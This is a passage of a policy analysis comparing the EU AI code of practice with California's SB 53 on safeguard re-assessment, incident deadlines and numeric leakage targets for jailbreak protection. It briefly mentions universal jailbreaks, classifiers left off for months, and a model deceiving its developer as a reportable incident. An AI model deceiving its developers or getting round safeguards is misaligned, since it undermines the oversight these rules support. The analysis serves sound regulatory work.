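The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 is a law, and its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

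| | EU code, safety chapter (July 2025) | California's SB 53 (in force from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular re-assessment | An updated model report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | A yearly review of the company's safety framework, but no interval for re-testing a released model |
| Events that force a new assessment | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after a change in capabilities or use, a serious incident or a near miss | None set by the law for a model already released, though a company must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version |
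| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Numerical control target for safeguards | None | None |

The EU code is much stronger on re-assessment. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the earlier safety case, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Under the code, companies should also give outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models and to versions with the fewest safeguards. With both, an evaluator could compare the answers attackers get from the product with what the model could do unprotected, which is roughly what is needed to estimate leakage.

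A company doesn't have to make the six-month update to its report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed. This exception makes sense for pre-mitigation risk, but leakage can rise without any change to the model because attackers have improved. The company then has to reopen the assessment only if it has reasonable grounds to think its safety case no longer holds. A company that doesn't look for new jailbreaks is less likely to have such grounds, although the code does require monitoring after release.

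SB 53 leaves more to the developer. A company's framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and decides when to revise the framework, but the company largely decides how to do each of these. The law requires summaries of risks from the internal use of models every three months by default, but sets no comparable schedule for safeguards on public products.

The incident deadlines mostly start only once harm has happened, even if a safeguard failed earlier. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves injury, death, a catastrophe or a model that deceives its developer. The EU code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. A universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause serious harm would usually not trigger either deadline. Anthropic's classifiers were off for eleven months, but that would probably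 not have triggered one either, because the company found no clearly concerning misuse.

Even when a deadline applies, it is for reporting the failure, not fixing it. The illustrative developer can tolerate about 11 days of complete safeguard failure a year, so it could reach that limit four days before a 15-day report was due. A rule for safeguards would need a separate repair deadline, counted from when a developer confirms a serious jailbreak or discovers that its classifiers have stopped working.

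The rules omit numerical limits partly on purpose. A single leakage limit for every model would make little sense, because the right limit depends on how risky the model is without safeguards, and naming a specific test would encourage companies to train their models for it. But a regulator could still require each company to state its own limit, describe its test and report the result.

SB 53 may discourage companies from voluntarily publishing numeric targets for their safeguards. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. California's attorney general can enforce a promise to keep leakage below 5% much more easily than a promise of "appropriate safeguards". xAI dropped its 1-in-20 target six months after the law took effect, though there is no evidence that the law was the reason. Requiring every large developer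 to publish a figure would remove this incentive to be vague.
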